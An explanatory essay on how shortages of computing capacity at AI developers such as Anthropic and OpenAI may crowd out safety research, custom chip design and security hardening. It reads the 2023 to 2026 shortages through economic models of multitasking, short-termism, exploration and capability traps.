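# How shortages of computing capacity crowd out long-term investment at AI developers

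## How AI developers divide scarce computing capacity

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train and run them on specialised chips in data centres. The industry calls the processing capacity of these chips *compute* and measures it in chip-hours or money spent. Since 2023, customers have often wanted more AI service than the developers' chips could supply. During such a capacity crunch, long-horizon investment (work whose main benefit comes a year or more later) has to compete with paying customers for every chip. This investment includes safety research, the design of a company's own chips, and security against theft and break-ins.

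Economists speak of crowding out when one use of a scarce resource shrinks because another has become more valuable. Observers disagree about whether this happens at AI developers. Some think urgent demand pushes long-term work aside. Others expect the revenue that comes with a computing shortage to pay for more long-term work, or think that which long-term work survives depends on rivalry between developers. Most research on corporate short-termism examines pressure on profits or cash, where a company cuts research because it cannot afford it. A company short of computing capacity may be growing fast and have plenty of money but still lack the chips.

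### What the chips do

Inference, the use that customers see, means running a trained model to produce answers. A chatbot question occupies part of a chip for seconds, while a coding agent on a long job can keep chips busy for hours. Capability research covers the experiments and training runs meant to make models more capable, and a single large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, study their internal workings and try training methods that might reduce harm. Much of that work needs the newest and largest models, which cost the most to run.

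Developers also run models for their own staff, who use them to write code and run experiments. They use compute for monitoring too, where one model reads what another has done and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. Monitoring takes some compute each time the watched model acts, so the total rises with use.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a simplified model that divides compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The shares must add up to one, so an extra point for safety has to come from customers or capability research. The starting shares of 45 per cent for customers, 50 per cent for capability research and 5 per cent for safety are assumptions, not measurements. Total compute in the model doubles every six months, so a fixed 5 per cent share provides twice as much compute after half a year.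 A use can therefore lose share while its compute grows, and anyone who claims that crowding out has happened needs to state whether they mean a smaller share or less compute.

AI developers can often move chips from one use to another. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus, on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan), which it divides among paying customers, its own staff, research and building new models. Anthropic also states there that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available.

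*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. With such software, managers can move chips from an experiment to customers by changing a schedule, which is far faster than building a data centre. But Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to its new needs. Gan gives the example of compute built for training once the training has ended.

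### Why supply cannot rise quickly

AI chips need a building with a power supply. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes one expansion in detail. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025. Five project companies then borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for Anthropic. Epoch AI points out that empty land is no substitute for a powered site, which comes with a large grid connection, permits, equipment and a builder ready to start. The chip racks are financed separately, and the lenders expected to release that money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrived.

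Delivered hardware also takes time to come into use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and first revenue. It had cut this to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Further up the supply chain, suppliers are taking orders years ahead. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the memory maker Micron had commitments for more than 75 per cent of its fiscal 2027 shipments, and that the head of Coherent, another supplier, described 2027 as "basically booked out".

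Developers could order far more capacity far earlier, but they would be guessing at demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that they often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and that buying too much erodes margins while buying too little sends customers to a rival. Citing the prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has to pay for its compute whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. Forlini counts $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 and 2027, some of them lasting 20 years, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, too late to ease the usage limits customers run into in 2026.

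During a shortage, developers can rent a little more capacity by paying more for it, though this mostly moves chips from one company to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity in its Colossus data centres. The agreements run to May 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic's amended prospectus reports spending of $5.0 billion in a single quarter on short-term compute, which the company buys at higher cost when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

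### Engineers, managers and cash

A developer that is short of compute can also run short of engineers' time and senior managers' attention. The engineers who could harden a network are often the same people who can keep an overloaded service running. Senior managers can follow only a limited number of projects closely, and during a shortage they have to deal with outages, angry customers and supplier negotiations every week.

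Long-horizon investments draw on these resources in different proportions. Safety research needs both chips and skilled researchers, so a shortage of compute limits it directly. Developing a custom chip, a processor designed by or for one developer to run its own models, uses comparatively little compute. It takes specialist engineers, a lot of cash and executives who will stay committed for years before the first chip arrives. Security hardening makes it harder to steal a model, break into the company's systems or get out of a test environment. It mostly takes engineers' time, plus the attention of managers who must insist on controls that slow their colleagues down. A chip shortage affects security and chip design indirectly, by taking up the time of the people they need.

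Cash was not obviously short at Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at about $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. (Forlini's total for the commitments is $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz's probably also includes $125.2 billion of data-centre leases and up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX deals.) In August, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Two months later, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described "fear and exasperation" among the lenders who fund the boom. If money does become the limit, which is the more familiar kind of pressure, a project that needs a lot of cash, such as a custom chip, would be more exposed than it is to a shortage of compute.

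### What an experiment costs in a crunch

When a developer uses a chip for one purpose, it gives up the chance to use that chip for something else. The value of the best alternative use is the opportunity cost, and during a shortage it can be much larger than what the developer pays for the chip.

In a hypothetical example, a developer pays $1 for a chip-hour that normally earns $1.20 from customers, and its safety team wants 10,000 chip-hours for an experiment. If more chips are available, the company rents them for $10,000 and serves its customers as before. If no more are available that week, it gives up $12,000 of sales to run the experiment. An experiment that the company values at $1.20 or more per chip-hour goes ahead in either case.

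Then demand jumps, and a chip-hour earns $3. The experiment still costs $10,000, but the company now turns away $30,000 of sales to run it. Suppose the result is worth $20,000 to the company, or $2 per chip-hour. That is twice what the chips cost, and a month earlier the company would have run the experiment without question. Now it doesn't, because a safety experiment must be worth $3 per chip-hour to justify the chips it uses.

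Capability research has to clear the same $3 threshold, but managers can estimate its value more easily because a better model brings in customers. If managers expect the shortage to last only three months, they have reason to postpone the experiment but not to cancel it. However, there may be another shortage when the postponed experiment is due to run.

Anthropic's real figures for the second quarter of 2026 fall between the two invented ones. Forlini reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, or a little over $2 of revenue for each dollar of compute. This average probably includes chips used only for research, in which case the chips that served customers earned more. The number that matters for the safety team is what one additional chip-hour would have earned, and it cannot be calculated from this average.

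### Shortages and rationing, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, demand soon exceeded its supply of chips. The company's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but this was still not enough. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its paid ChatGPT plan for about a month. In February 2025 it released its GPT-4.5 model first to subscribers who paid $200 a month because, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, the company was out of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025.

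Anthropic was especially short of compute in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to roughly quadruple their compute over the year, or about 40 per cent growth a quarter. Revenue is a loose guide to how much compute customers use, but a gap that wide was bound to affect the service. The Information reported that Claude was available less of the time as server capacity fell behind demand, and in April Axios described paying customers facing usage limits and outages. Anthropic also had a model on the way that needed more compute, Claude Mythos, which it described as "very expensive" in a blog post that it made public by accident.

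Higher prices rationed some of the capacity, most visibly in the market where developers rent chips. GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 per cent by May, according to Epoch AI. AI companies mostly charge business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. Token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Between late August and late November, the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48 per cent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent, according to figures in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The price of an AI service is therefore a poor guide to how scarce chips are, and usage limits and outages are probably better ones.

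### Signs of easing in late 2026

Duprey reports that Altman said at a Semafor event on November 16, 2026 that many chipmakers were "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". Altman expected demand for compute to keep growing in the long run, but doubted that supply and demand would match over shorter periods. He is one of the world's largest chip buyers, and buyers get better terms when sellers fear a surplus.

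Within two weeks, there was evidence beyond his own statement. Parekh, citing reports from the research firm SemiAnalysis and others, writes that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered to new customers at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to offload servers, as reported in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that one seller was a well-known startup with revenue of tens of millions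 of dollars a month.

This fall did not undo the earlier rise in rents. The index firm Ornn priced the B200 at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months before, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch. Ornn's B200 index had dropped only about 9 per cent from its early November peak, though its index for the newer B300 was down 24 per cent since mid-October. McKay cautions that such data come largely from small specialist clouds, while the giant cloud companies account for most of the demand. Anthropic was also taking over spare capacity from SpaceX's AI unit while giving up the H200s, so its move looks more like a change of hardware than a loss of customers.

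JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, Parekh reports. A surplus would make a safety experiment easier to justify, but the experiment could still cost the developer income. If the developer's contract allows it to sublet an idle chip for $5 an hour, it gives up $5 for every hour that the safety team uses the chip.

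## The view that urgent demand pushes out work that pays later

During a shortage, a manager at an AI developer can look up what an hour on a chip would earn from customers, but there is no such figure for the value of a safety experiment or a better-defended network. People who think demand pushes out long-term work believe this difference tips most close decisions toward customers, even where managers are competent and want the long-term work done.

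The best arguments for this view come from economics and management research published between 1989 and 2002, none of it about AI. Some of that research is about pressure on profits, so it may not apply to a company with more orders than it can fill.

### Rewards for work that managers can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores in basic skills, so the teachers have a reason to spend less time on creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

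In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t1 and t2, and minds only the total effort. The employer can measure only the first task, as x = t1 + error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of a for each unit of x. Because an extra hour earns the bonus a on the first task and nothing on the second, any bonus, however small, leads the worker to put all their effort into the first.

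An employer that needs both tasks therefore does best by paying no bonus, even if it can measure the first task perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will still happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

Often the two tasks compete only in part. The best bonus is then

a = (B1 − k × B2) / (1 + R)

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of each task, and k is the amount of the second task that one more unit of the first displaces. R grows with the error in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. Suppose one more unit of measured work is worth $300 and displaces 0.8 units of unmeasured work worth $400 a unit. The employer gains $300 and loses $320, so a bonus for the measured work does harm.

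At an AI developer, the person with two tasks may be a manager who divides chips between customers and research. The manager sees revenue, outages and waiting times every day, but the results of a safety experiment may not be clear for a year. In the earlier hypothetical example, a shortage raised the earnings of a chip-hour used for customers from $1.20 to $3. A manager whose promotion or shares depend on revenue then has two and a half times as strong an incentive to move a chip from research to customers, even though the pay scheme hasn't changed.

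The argument also applies to security. Holmstrom and Milgrom extend the model to workers who both use a machine and maintain it. The firm can count what the machine produces but can't easily tell how much value the machine has lost, so paying by output encourages workers to neglect maintenance. A developer's network is a similar asset. An engineer who ships a new feature in a month has visible output, while one who spends the month removing old access rights makes a break-in less likely by an amount nobody can measure.

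However, the model describes what a sensible employer would do, and such an employer can weaken the bonus, ban competing activities, or split the work. Giving the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another keeps strong rewards for the first from distorting the work of the second. A separate safety team is an example of the last of these remedies. It protects the researchers' time, but they still need chips from a pool that the whole company shares, and the person who divides that pool may have revenue targets.

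### Inflated results that fool nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows that pressure from the stock market may lead managers to inflate profits even when investors see through it. Many economists at the time dismissed the idea that this pressure made managers short-sighted. They argued that managers who cared about the share price had no reason to inflate profits, because investors would not be fooled.

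In his model, part of a company's profit lasts and part is luck. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so investors use this year's profit to forecast later ones. Managers can secretly raise this year's profit by skipping a good investment, which lowers next year's profit by more. Managers care about today's share price because they may sell some of their own shares, face a takeover or need to issue new stock.

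Suppose a company would earn $100 million if it skipped no investments, and investors expect it to add $10 million by skipping some. If it reports $110 million, investors subtract $10 million and value it correctly. If the manager skips nothing and reports $100 million, investors still subtract $10 million, because they can't see that the manager made every investment, and they value the company as if it had earned $90 million. The manager therefore skips investments to keep the company from being undervalued.

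If investors expected honest reports, they would believe a manager who reported an inflated $110 million, so every manager would be tempted to do it. The only stable outcome is that managers inflate their reports and investors expect them to. Investors then value the company correctly, but it still loses good investments every year. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off.

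The size of the loss follows from a formula. Managers keep borrowing from next year's profit until the last extra dollar this year costs them

(1 + r) / (1 − p) × (1 + p × q / r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return that shareholders require, p is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and q is the weight that investors give to current profit in their forecasts. If p is zero, the cost is 1 + r, which is the right rate for the company. If r is 10 per cent, p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the cost is $1.83. A manager who plans to sell only a tenth of their shares would then turn down an investment with a return of 80 per cent.

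Profit is probably the wrong measure for a fast-growing AI developer. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom described, and study how investors shift their emphasis from one to the other. If investors judge a developer by its revenue growth, its managers can inflate that figure by moving chips from research to serving customers before the quarter ends. This adds revenue at once when customers want more computing than the developer can supply, but would gain nothing if the developer had spare chips.

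The inflation works only if outsiders can't see what the company has skipped. Stein therefore expects managers to spare plant and equipment, which the accounts show clearly, and to cut spending that looks like an ordinary running cost. Outsiders can easily see an AI developer's data centres and publicly announced chip projects, but they usually can't tell how much compute its safety team received last quarter.

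His own example of a company only partly supports this idea. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, had invested in small technology firms whose losses did not appear in its income statement. After a change in accounting rules in 1985 brought those losses into its reported profits, its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This fits the idea that managers protect reported profit. But investment fell even though the new losses were listed separately from ordinary running costs, where investors could identify them.

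Stein expects less of this behaviour at start-ups, because investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current profits. That was probably true of the AI developers in 2023. By late 2026 Anthropic had tens of billions of dollars in annualised revenue and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors could extrapolate much more from its quarterly figures.

### What organisations learn from experience

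Short-sightedness can also arise without bonuses or shareholders. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, divides what organisations do into exploitation (using and refining what already works) and exploration (searching for something new). The returns from exploration are less certain, come later, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that did the work.

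An organisation that adjusts its spending to its results therefore sees the returns from exploitation first. It then does more exploitation and gets better at it, which raises the return further and makes experiments look worse by comparison. March warns that an organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it never gives a better one a fair trial.

Suppose a developer switches 1,000 chips to serving customers on Monday. By Tuesday its managers can see the extra revenue. Researchers studying how models work internally might use the same chips for three months and find nothing, or find something that another team uses two years later. If their discovery prevents an accident, the people who benefit may be outside the company. After several shortages, the managers are practiced at moving chips to customers, and they remember many transfers that worked and a few experiments with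 unclear results.

March simulates an organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. Members gradually adopt the official view, which in turn shifts toward the beliefs of members who have more of the facts right. When members conform quickly, the organisation ends up knowing less, because dissenters change their minds before anyone has learned from them. Nobody has an obvious reason to volunteer as a slow learner, because fast learners get most of the benefit from the new knowledge that slow learners mostly supply. A research group that sticks with an unpopular idea through a shortage is in a similar position, since it bears the burden of a search whose results others will use.

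### The capability trap

The closest match to a capacity crunch comes from factories and engineering departments. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) starts from a gap between the output an organisation wants and the output it delivers. The gap can come from customers' orders, so the argument applies to a company with excess demand and healthy profits.

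When output falls short, managers can get people to produce for more hours or improve the process. Improvement lasts longer, but it takes months or years to work. So managers press for more production, and once people are already working through their breaks and evenings, they start to skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately because machines that would have stopped for maintenance keep running. Later, the machines break down more often and output falls. Managers then press harder, and people skip more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

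The trap is more dangerous when capacity is fully used. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how improvement work reduces output more when there is less slack. Engineers can experiment on an idle machine with almost no loss of output, but if every machine is busy, each experiment takes away output that customers are waiting for. The same is true of chips, which explains why long-term work could be safe for years in a growing company and then come under pressure within weeks.

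Repenning and Sterman describe why managers often don't notice that they are in a trap. Suppose managers need six more hours of productive work a week from each employee, believe that people are slacking, and apply pressure. The employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training without telling the managers. The managers see six extra hours and conclude that pressure works, although they have overestimated its effect on effort by a factor of three. When output falls months later, they blame the employees again.

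Companies reinforce the habit by promoting the people who rescue late projects, and those people go on to favour others like themselves. An engineer at a car company told the researchers, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." In computer security, colleagues see who restored the service after a break-in, but they cannot know which of last year's repairs prevented one.

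A backlog of problems can also hide the effect of a cut. Suppose a security team finds 30 new weaknesses a month and repairs 50. If managers move some of its engineers elsewhere and the team repairs 35, the backlog still shrinks, and the cut looks harmless. If they take more engineers and repairs fall to 25, the backlog starts to grow, but people outside the team may not notice for a long time.

### The trap in numbers

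A small model with invented numbers shows how the early gain misleads. Let w be the share of time that people spend producing, and let C be their capability, or how much they produce for each unit of that time. Output is w × C. Capability changes by

0.5 × (1 − w) − 0.1 × C

per period. The first part is the gain from time spent on upkeep and improvement, and the second part is wear. If people spend 80 per cent of their time producing, capability stays at 1.00, where gain and wear are both 0.10, and output stays at 0.80.

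Now orders surge, and managers raise w to 0.95. Output rises to 0.95, but the gain from upkeep falls from 0.10 to 0.025 per period, and capability starts to decline.

| Periods after the change | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.24 |

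Output falls back below 0.80 after about 2.4 periods, so a manager who changed jobs after two periods would leave with a record of success. After about 4.9 periods, the organisation has produced less in total than if it had changed nothing.

Suppose the manager stays and, when output slips back to 0.80, cuts the remaining upkeep by raising w to 1.00. Output rises to 0.84, but this time it falls below 0.80 again after half a period, and there is no upkeep left to cut. If the organisation tries to recover from an output of 0.24 by going back to spending 80 per cent of its time producing, output first drops to 0.20, then takes about 20 periods to reach 0.72.

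At an AI developer, C could be the number of customer requests that a chip handles in an hour. Engineers raise it by improving the software that runs the models. If managers move them from that work to today's outages, the company serves more customers this week, but each chip handles fewer requests next year and the shortage gets worse. Neglecting security can have the same effect, because a serious break-in takes engineers away from their other work.

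Safety research fits the trap less well. If a developer stops studying the internal workings of its models, its chips will handle just as many requests next year. The loss may appear as an accident, a model the company can't safely release, or harm to people elsewhere. The cut therefore doesn't create a new shortage that forces further cuts, but managers also don't see falling output that might make them reconsider. The case that safety research is vulnerable depends more on its results being hard to measure and slow to arrive.

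### Which work would go first

These arguments suggest that managers first cut work whose benefit is late and hard to measure. The order of cuts also depends on how easily work can be paused. A researcher can stop an experiment in minutes and restart it next month, whereas a chip project that stops may lose its engineers and its place in a factory's schedule. It also matters whether someone outside the company, such as a customer with a contract, a supplier or a regulator, will complain or demand payment if the company neglects the work.

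The table ranks several kinds of work by these four features, starting with the most exposed. The ranking is an inference from the research, which does not discuss these projects.

| Work | When the benefit comes | Can managers measure it? | Can they pause it? | Outside claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory safety research | After years | Hardly | Within minutes | None |
| Preventive security hardening | When an attack fails | Hardly | Easily, task by task | Some customers and auditors |
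| Exploratory capability research | After a year or more | Partly, by test scores | Within minutes | None |
| More efficient serving software | After weeks or months | Yes | Easily | None |
| Safety tests before a release | At the release | Partly | Only by delaying or skipping them | Regulators and some customers |
| Custom chips | After several years | Yes, by milestones | At high cost | Suppliers |
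| Training the next main model | After months | Yes, by test scores and sales | At high cost | Customers and investors |

Custom chip projects pay off very late, but they are low on the list of work likely to be cut because stopping them is expensive and suppliers have contracts. Their position also depends on the company having enough cash.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said publicly that his safety team had struggled for compute, although the company had pledged 20 per cent of its compute to the team's work.

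### Why capability research survives

Developers spend heavily on capability research during shortages, even though a new training method may take more than a year to earn anything. This counts against the view that they neglect any work that pays later. If managers simply preferred quick returns, they would also use the research chips to serve customers.

Measurement is part of the answer, because researchers can test a new method on a small model within days, and managers can weigh the scores against lost sales.

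Competition for first place may also play a part. March treats each organisation's performance as a random draw with a certain average and spread. With only one rival, an organisation improves its chance of winning by raising its average, and the spread makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, winning increasingly requires an exceptionally good draw, so a risky project can be worth funding even if it lowers the average. Capability research offers a chance of such a result. Safety research and security mostly make very bad results rarer, which helps a developer avoid finishing last but does little to help it finish first.

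These answers defend the argument but narrow it. A manager who funds a training run that won't bring results for 18 months is looking ahead. In the narrower version, urgent demand pushes out work that is hard to measure and doesn't help the company beat its rivals, whether or not the benefits come late. If that is right, a shortage should cut exploratory safety research much more than exploratory capability research, whereas it would cut both about equally if lateness were the deciding factor.

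### When it makes sense to wait

Postponing long-term work can also be the right decision. If managers in the model above raise w from 0.80 to 0.95 for one period and then lower it again, they gain 0.12 units of output during that period and lose 0.57 units while capability recovers. The temporary increase makes sense only if a unit of output during the shortage is worth at least about five times as much as a unit later.

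That result depends on the starting point. An organisation that spends 80 per cent of its time producing does too little upkeep. The best long-run split in this model is 50 per cent, which gives a steady output of 1.25. If managers start from that split and raise w to 0.65 for one period, they gain 0.35 units and later lose 0.36, so even a small rise in the value of output during the shortage would justify the change. In the earlier example the value of a chip-hour rose two and a half times, which would be enough for the organisation that starts at 50 per cent but far too little for the one that starts at 80. Only a developer that invests properly in normal times can justify a short interruption.

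The interruption must also end, but in most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, a temporary emphasis on production became routine. Some work also loses value if it is delayed. A test that would have found a dangerous flaw before a release is worth much less afterwards, although a general method for studying models may be nearly as useful three months later.

Finally, compute is easier to control than the effort that most of these models describe. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if an employer can measure an activity without error, it can get as much of that activity as it wants at no extra cost. A developer can count chip-hours almost exactly, so its chief executive could order that safety research receive 5 per cent of them and check every week. The count wouldn't show whether the researchers used those hours well. But if safety research lost its chips, the loss would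 be hard to blame on a middle manager's bonus, because the chief executive would have known about it and allowed it.

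## The view that growth and scarcity pay for long-term work

A shortage of compute makes experiments more expensive, but the demand that causes it also brings in money, so some observers expect long-term work to do better during a shortage. Investors are keen to fund a company with more orders than it can fill, so it can afford projects that a struggling company would drop. Anything that gets more answers out of each chip becomes more valuable. Large customers and regulators also start asking about security and testing, which gives the company a commercial reason to pay for them.

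Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 support part of this view. Kahn reports revenue of $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Although customers ran into usage limits during that period, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving them. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7, so managers who cared only about this year's sales would have moved many more chips to customers.

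Extra customers might have paid less than that average, and some of the research went into models that would be on sale within months. Most of the $9.7 billion probably paid for capability research, which tends to continue through shortages anyway. Still, a developer can evidently grow very fast, run short of chips and spend most of its computing budget on something other than serving current customers. This doesn't show how much of the spending reached safety researchers.

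### Work that saves chips

Economists call it induced innovation when scarcity pushes companies to invent ways of using less of a resource, and custom chips may be an example. How much a shortage helps such work depends on how much of the scarce resource the work itself uses.

Suppose engineers could rewrite a developer's software so that it serves the same customers with 1,000 fewer chips. This would save 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If chips rent for $1 an hour, the saving is worth $8.8 million, so a project that costs $10 million in salaries doesn't pay for itself within the year. If a chip-hour can earn $3 from customers, the saving is worth $26.3 million and the project does pay for itself.

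The project looks less attractive if it needs chips as well as engineers. If experiments use 5 million chip-hours to save 8.76 million, the return on each chip-hour invested is the same whether chips are scarce or plentiful. If the shortage ends before the savings begin, the company gives up $15 million of sales to save $8.8 million in rent.

Most safety experiments use chips without reducing the number needed for other work, so a shortage makes these experiments more expensive but no more beneficial. Research into monitoring that uses fewer chips is an exception.

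When engineers free up chips, a company may use them to earn revenue rather than to do research. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in December 2026 that using compute more efficiently would let the company put more of it toward earning revenue.

### What customers will pay for

About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use. A bank that sends confidential documents to Claude could stop the day after a break-in at Anthropic, so the company has good reason to prevent one. Anthropic is trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts with minimum payments. A careful buyer would check Anthropic's security before signing such a contract, but would have less power to punish neglect afterwards.

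Customers have the most reason to pay for things that protect them, such as data security, reliable answers and tests before a release. Exploratory safety research gives them little reason to choose one developer over another, especially if a developer publishes the results and its rivals can use them. A regulator could require such research, but it is much easier to check that a company ran a test than to judge whether its exploratory research was any good.

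### When a boom helps long-term investment

Aghion, Angeletos and colleagues (2009), in *Volatility and Growth*, model how a boom changes the mix of investment. Companies in the model divide capital between a short-term investment, which pays off after one period, and a long-term investment, which pays off after two and raises productivity more. The supply of capital is fixed, so one kind of investment can grow only if the other shrinks. A developer faces much the same trade-off with its chips during a shortage.

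If companies can borrow freely, they divide the capital so that

A1 × f′(K) = β × A2 × f′(Z)

K is short-term investment and Z is long-term investment. f′ is the extra output from one more unit of investment, which falls as investment grows. A1 and A2 are the productivity that companies expect one and two periods ahead, and β is a discount for the extra period companies wait for long-term returns. Booms fade, so a boom raises A1 by more than A2. This raises the opportunity cost of long-term investment, so companies shift capital to short-term investment.

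When credit is tight, a second effect makes companies more willing to start long-term projects in a boom. Before a long-term investment pays off, the company may face an unexpected bill, and it loses the investment if it can't pay. To pay, it can use its income from short-term investment and borrow up to a fixed multiple of that income. This income is higher in a boom, so more long-term projects survive.

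An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose output is the square root of investment, companies don't discount the future, and a boom raises A1 by 50 per cent and A2 by 25 per cent. Where credit is tight, a long-term project has a 60 per cent chance of surviving in normal times and an 80 per cent chance in a boom. Companies then put these shares of their capital into long-term investment:

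| Access to credit | Normal times | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 41% |
| Tight | 26% | 31% |

(The example leaves out one feature of the model: companies with tight credit also favour short-term investment because it gives them cash for the unexpected bill.)

A boom lowers the share of investment that goes to long-term work where credit is easy, but raises it where credit is tight if the chance of survival improves enough. Even in a boom, companies with tight credit invest less for the long term than those with easy credit.

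In this model, a boom helps long-term work only at companies that are short of money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. It could already pay almost any unexpected bill, so more demand does little to protect its long-term projects but still raises the opportunity cost of its chips.

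However, the result depends on the boom being temporary. If A1 and A2 both rise by 50 per cent, companies with easy credit keep the long-term share at 50 per cent. They increase it if they expect returns to rise more later than now. Many people at AI developers expect demand to grow for years, and a larger future market makes better models and custom chips more valuable. The chip shortage may end much sooner, when new data centres open. A developer could therefore be right to invest more in its next model and its own chips while postponing a safety experiment that would be just as useful next year.

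Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 21 OECD countries between 1960 and 2000. They used changes in the world prices of each country's traded commodities to identify good and bad times, and they measured long-term investment by the share of private investment that went into structures. Commodity price shocks changed that share more in countries with less private credit relative to GDP, but the overall investment rate showed no such pattern. Structures are a rough substitute for research, which Aghion and colleagues left out because international data on R&D were poor.

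### Research budgets in good and bad years

Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) measured R&D directly in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, using data on 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. They found that R&D investment rose in bad times and fell in good ones at firms without credit constraints. As credit constraints tightened, it began to move with the business cycle instead, but only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few tangible assets to offer as security.

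Among the more constrained French firms, R&D fell sharply in recessions but did not rise in proportion when business recovered. AI developers certainly depend on outside finance, and if they behave the same way, a good year won't fully restore the research that a bad year cut. But the French firms experienced ordinary upturns, in which a company with money can usually buy what its researchers need.

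The best evidence that growth pays for research comes from young American technology companies. *Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that cash flow and share sales had significant effects on R&D at young high-tech firms but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s.

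When share sales fell sharply after the boom, firms used cash reserves to limit cuts to R&D. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, estimate that young firms used their cash to reduce swings in R&D by about 75 per cent between 1998 and 2002. A change in funding that would otherwise have moved a firm's research budget by $20 million moved it by about $5 million. They explain this by the high cost of adjusting R&D. A large part of a research budget is salaries, and a company that dismisses its researchers loses what they know and may not get them back. Firms with easier access to finance appear to have kept R&D steady without using cash reserves.

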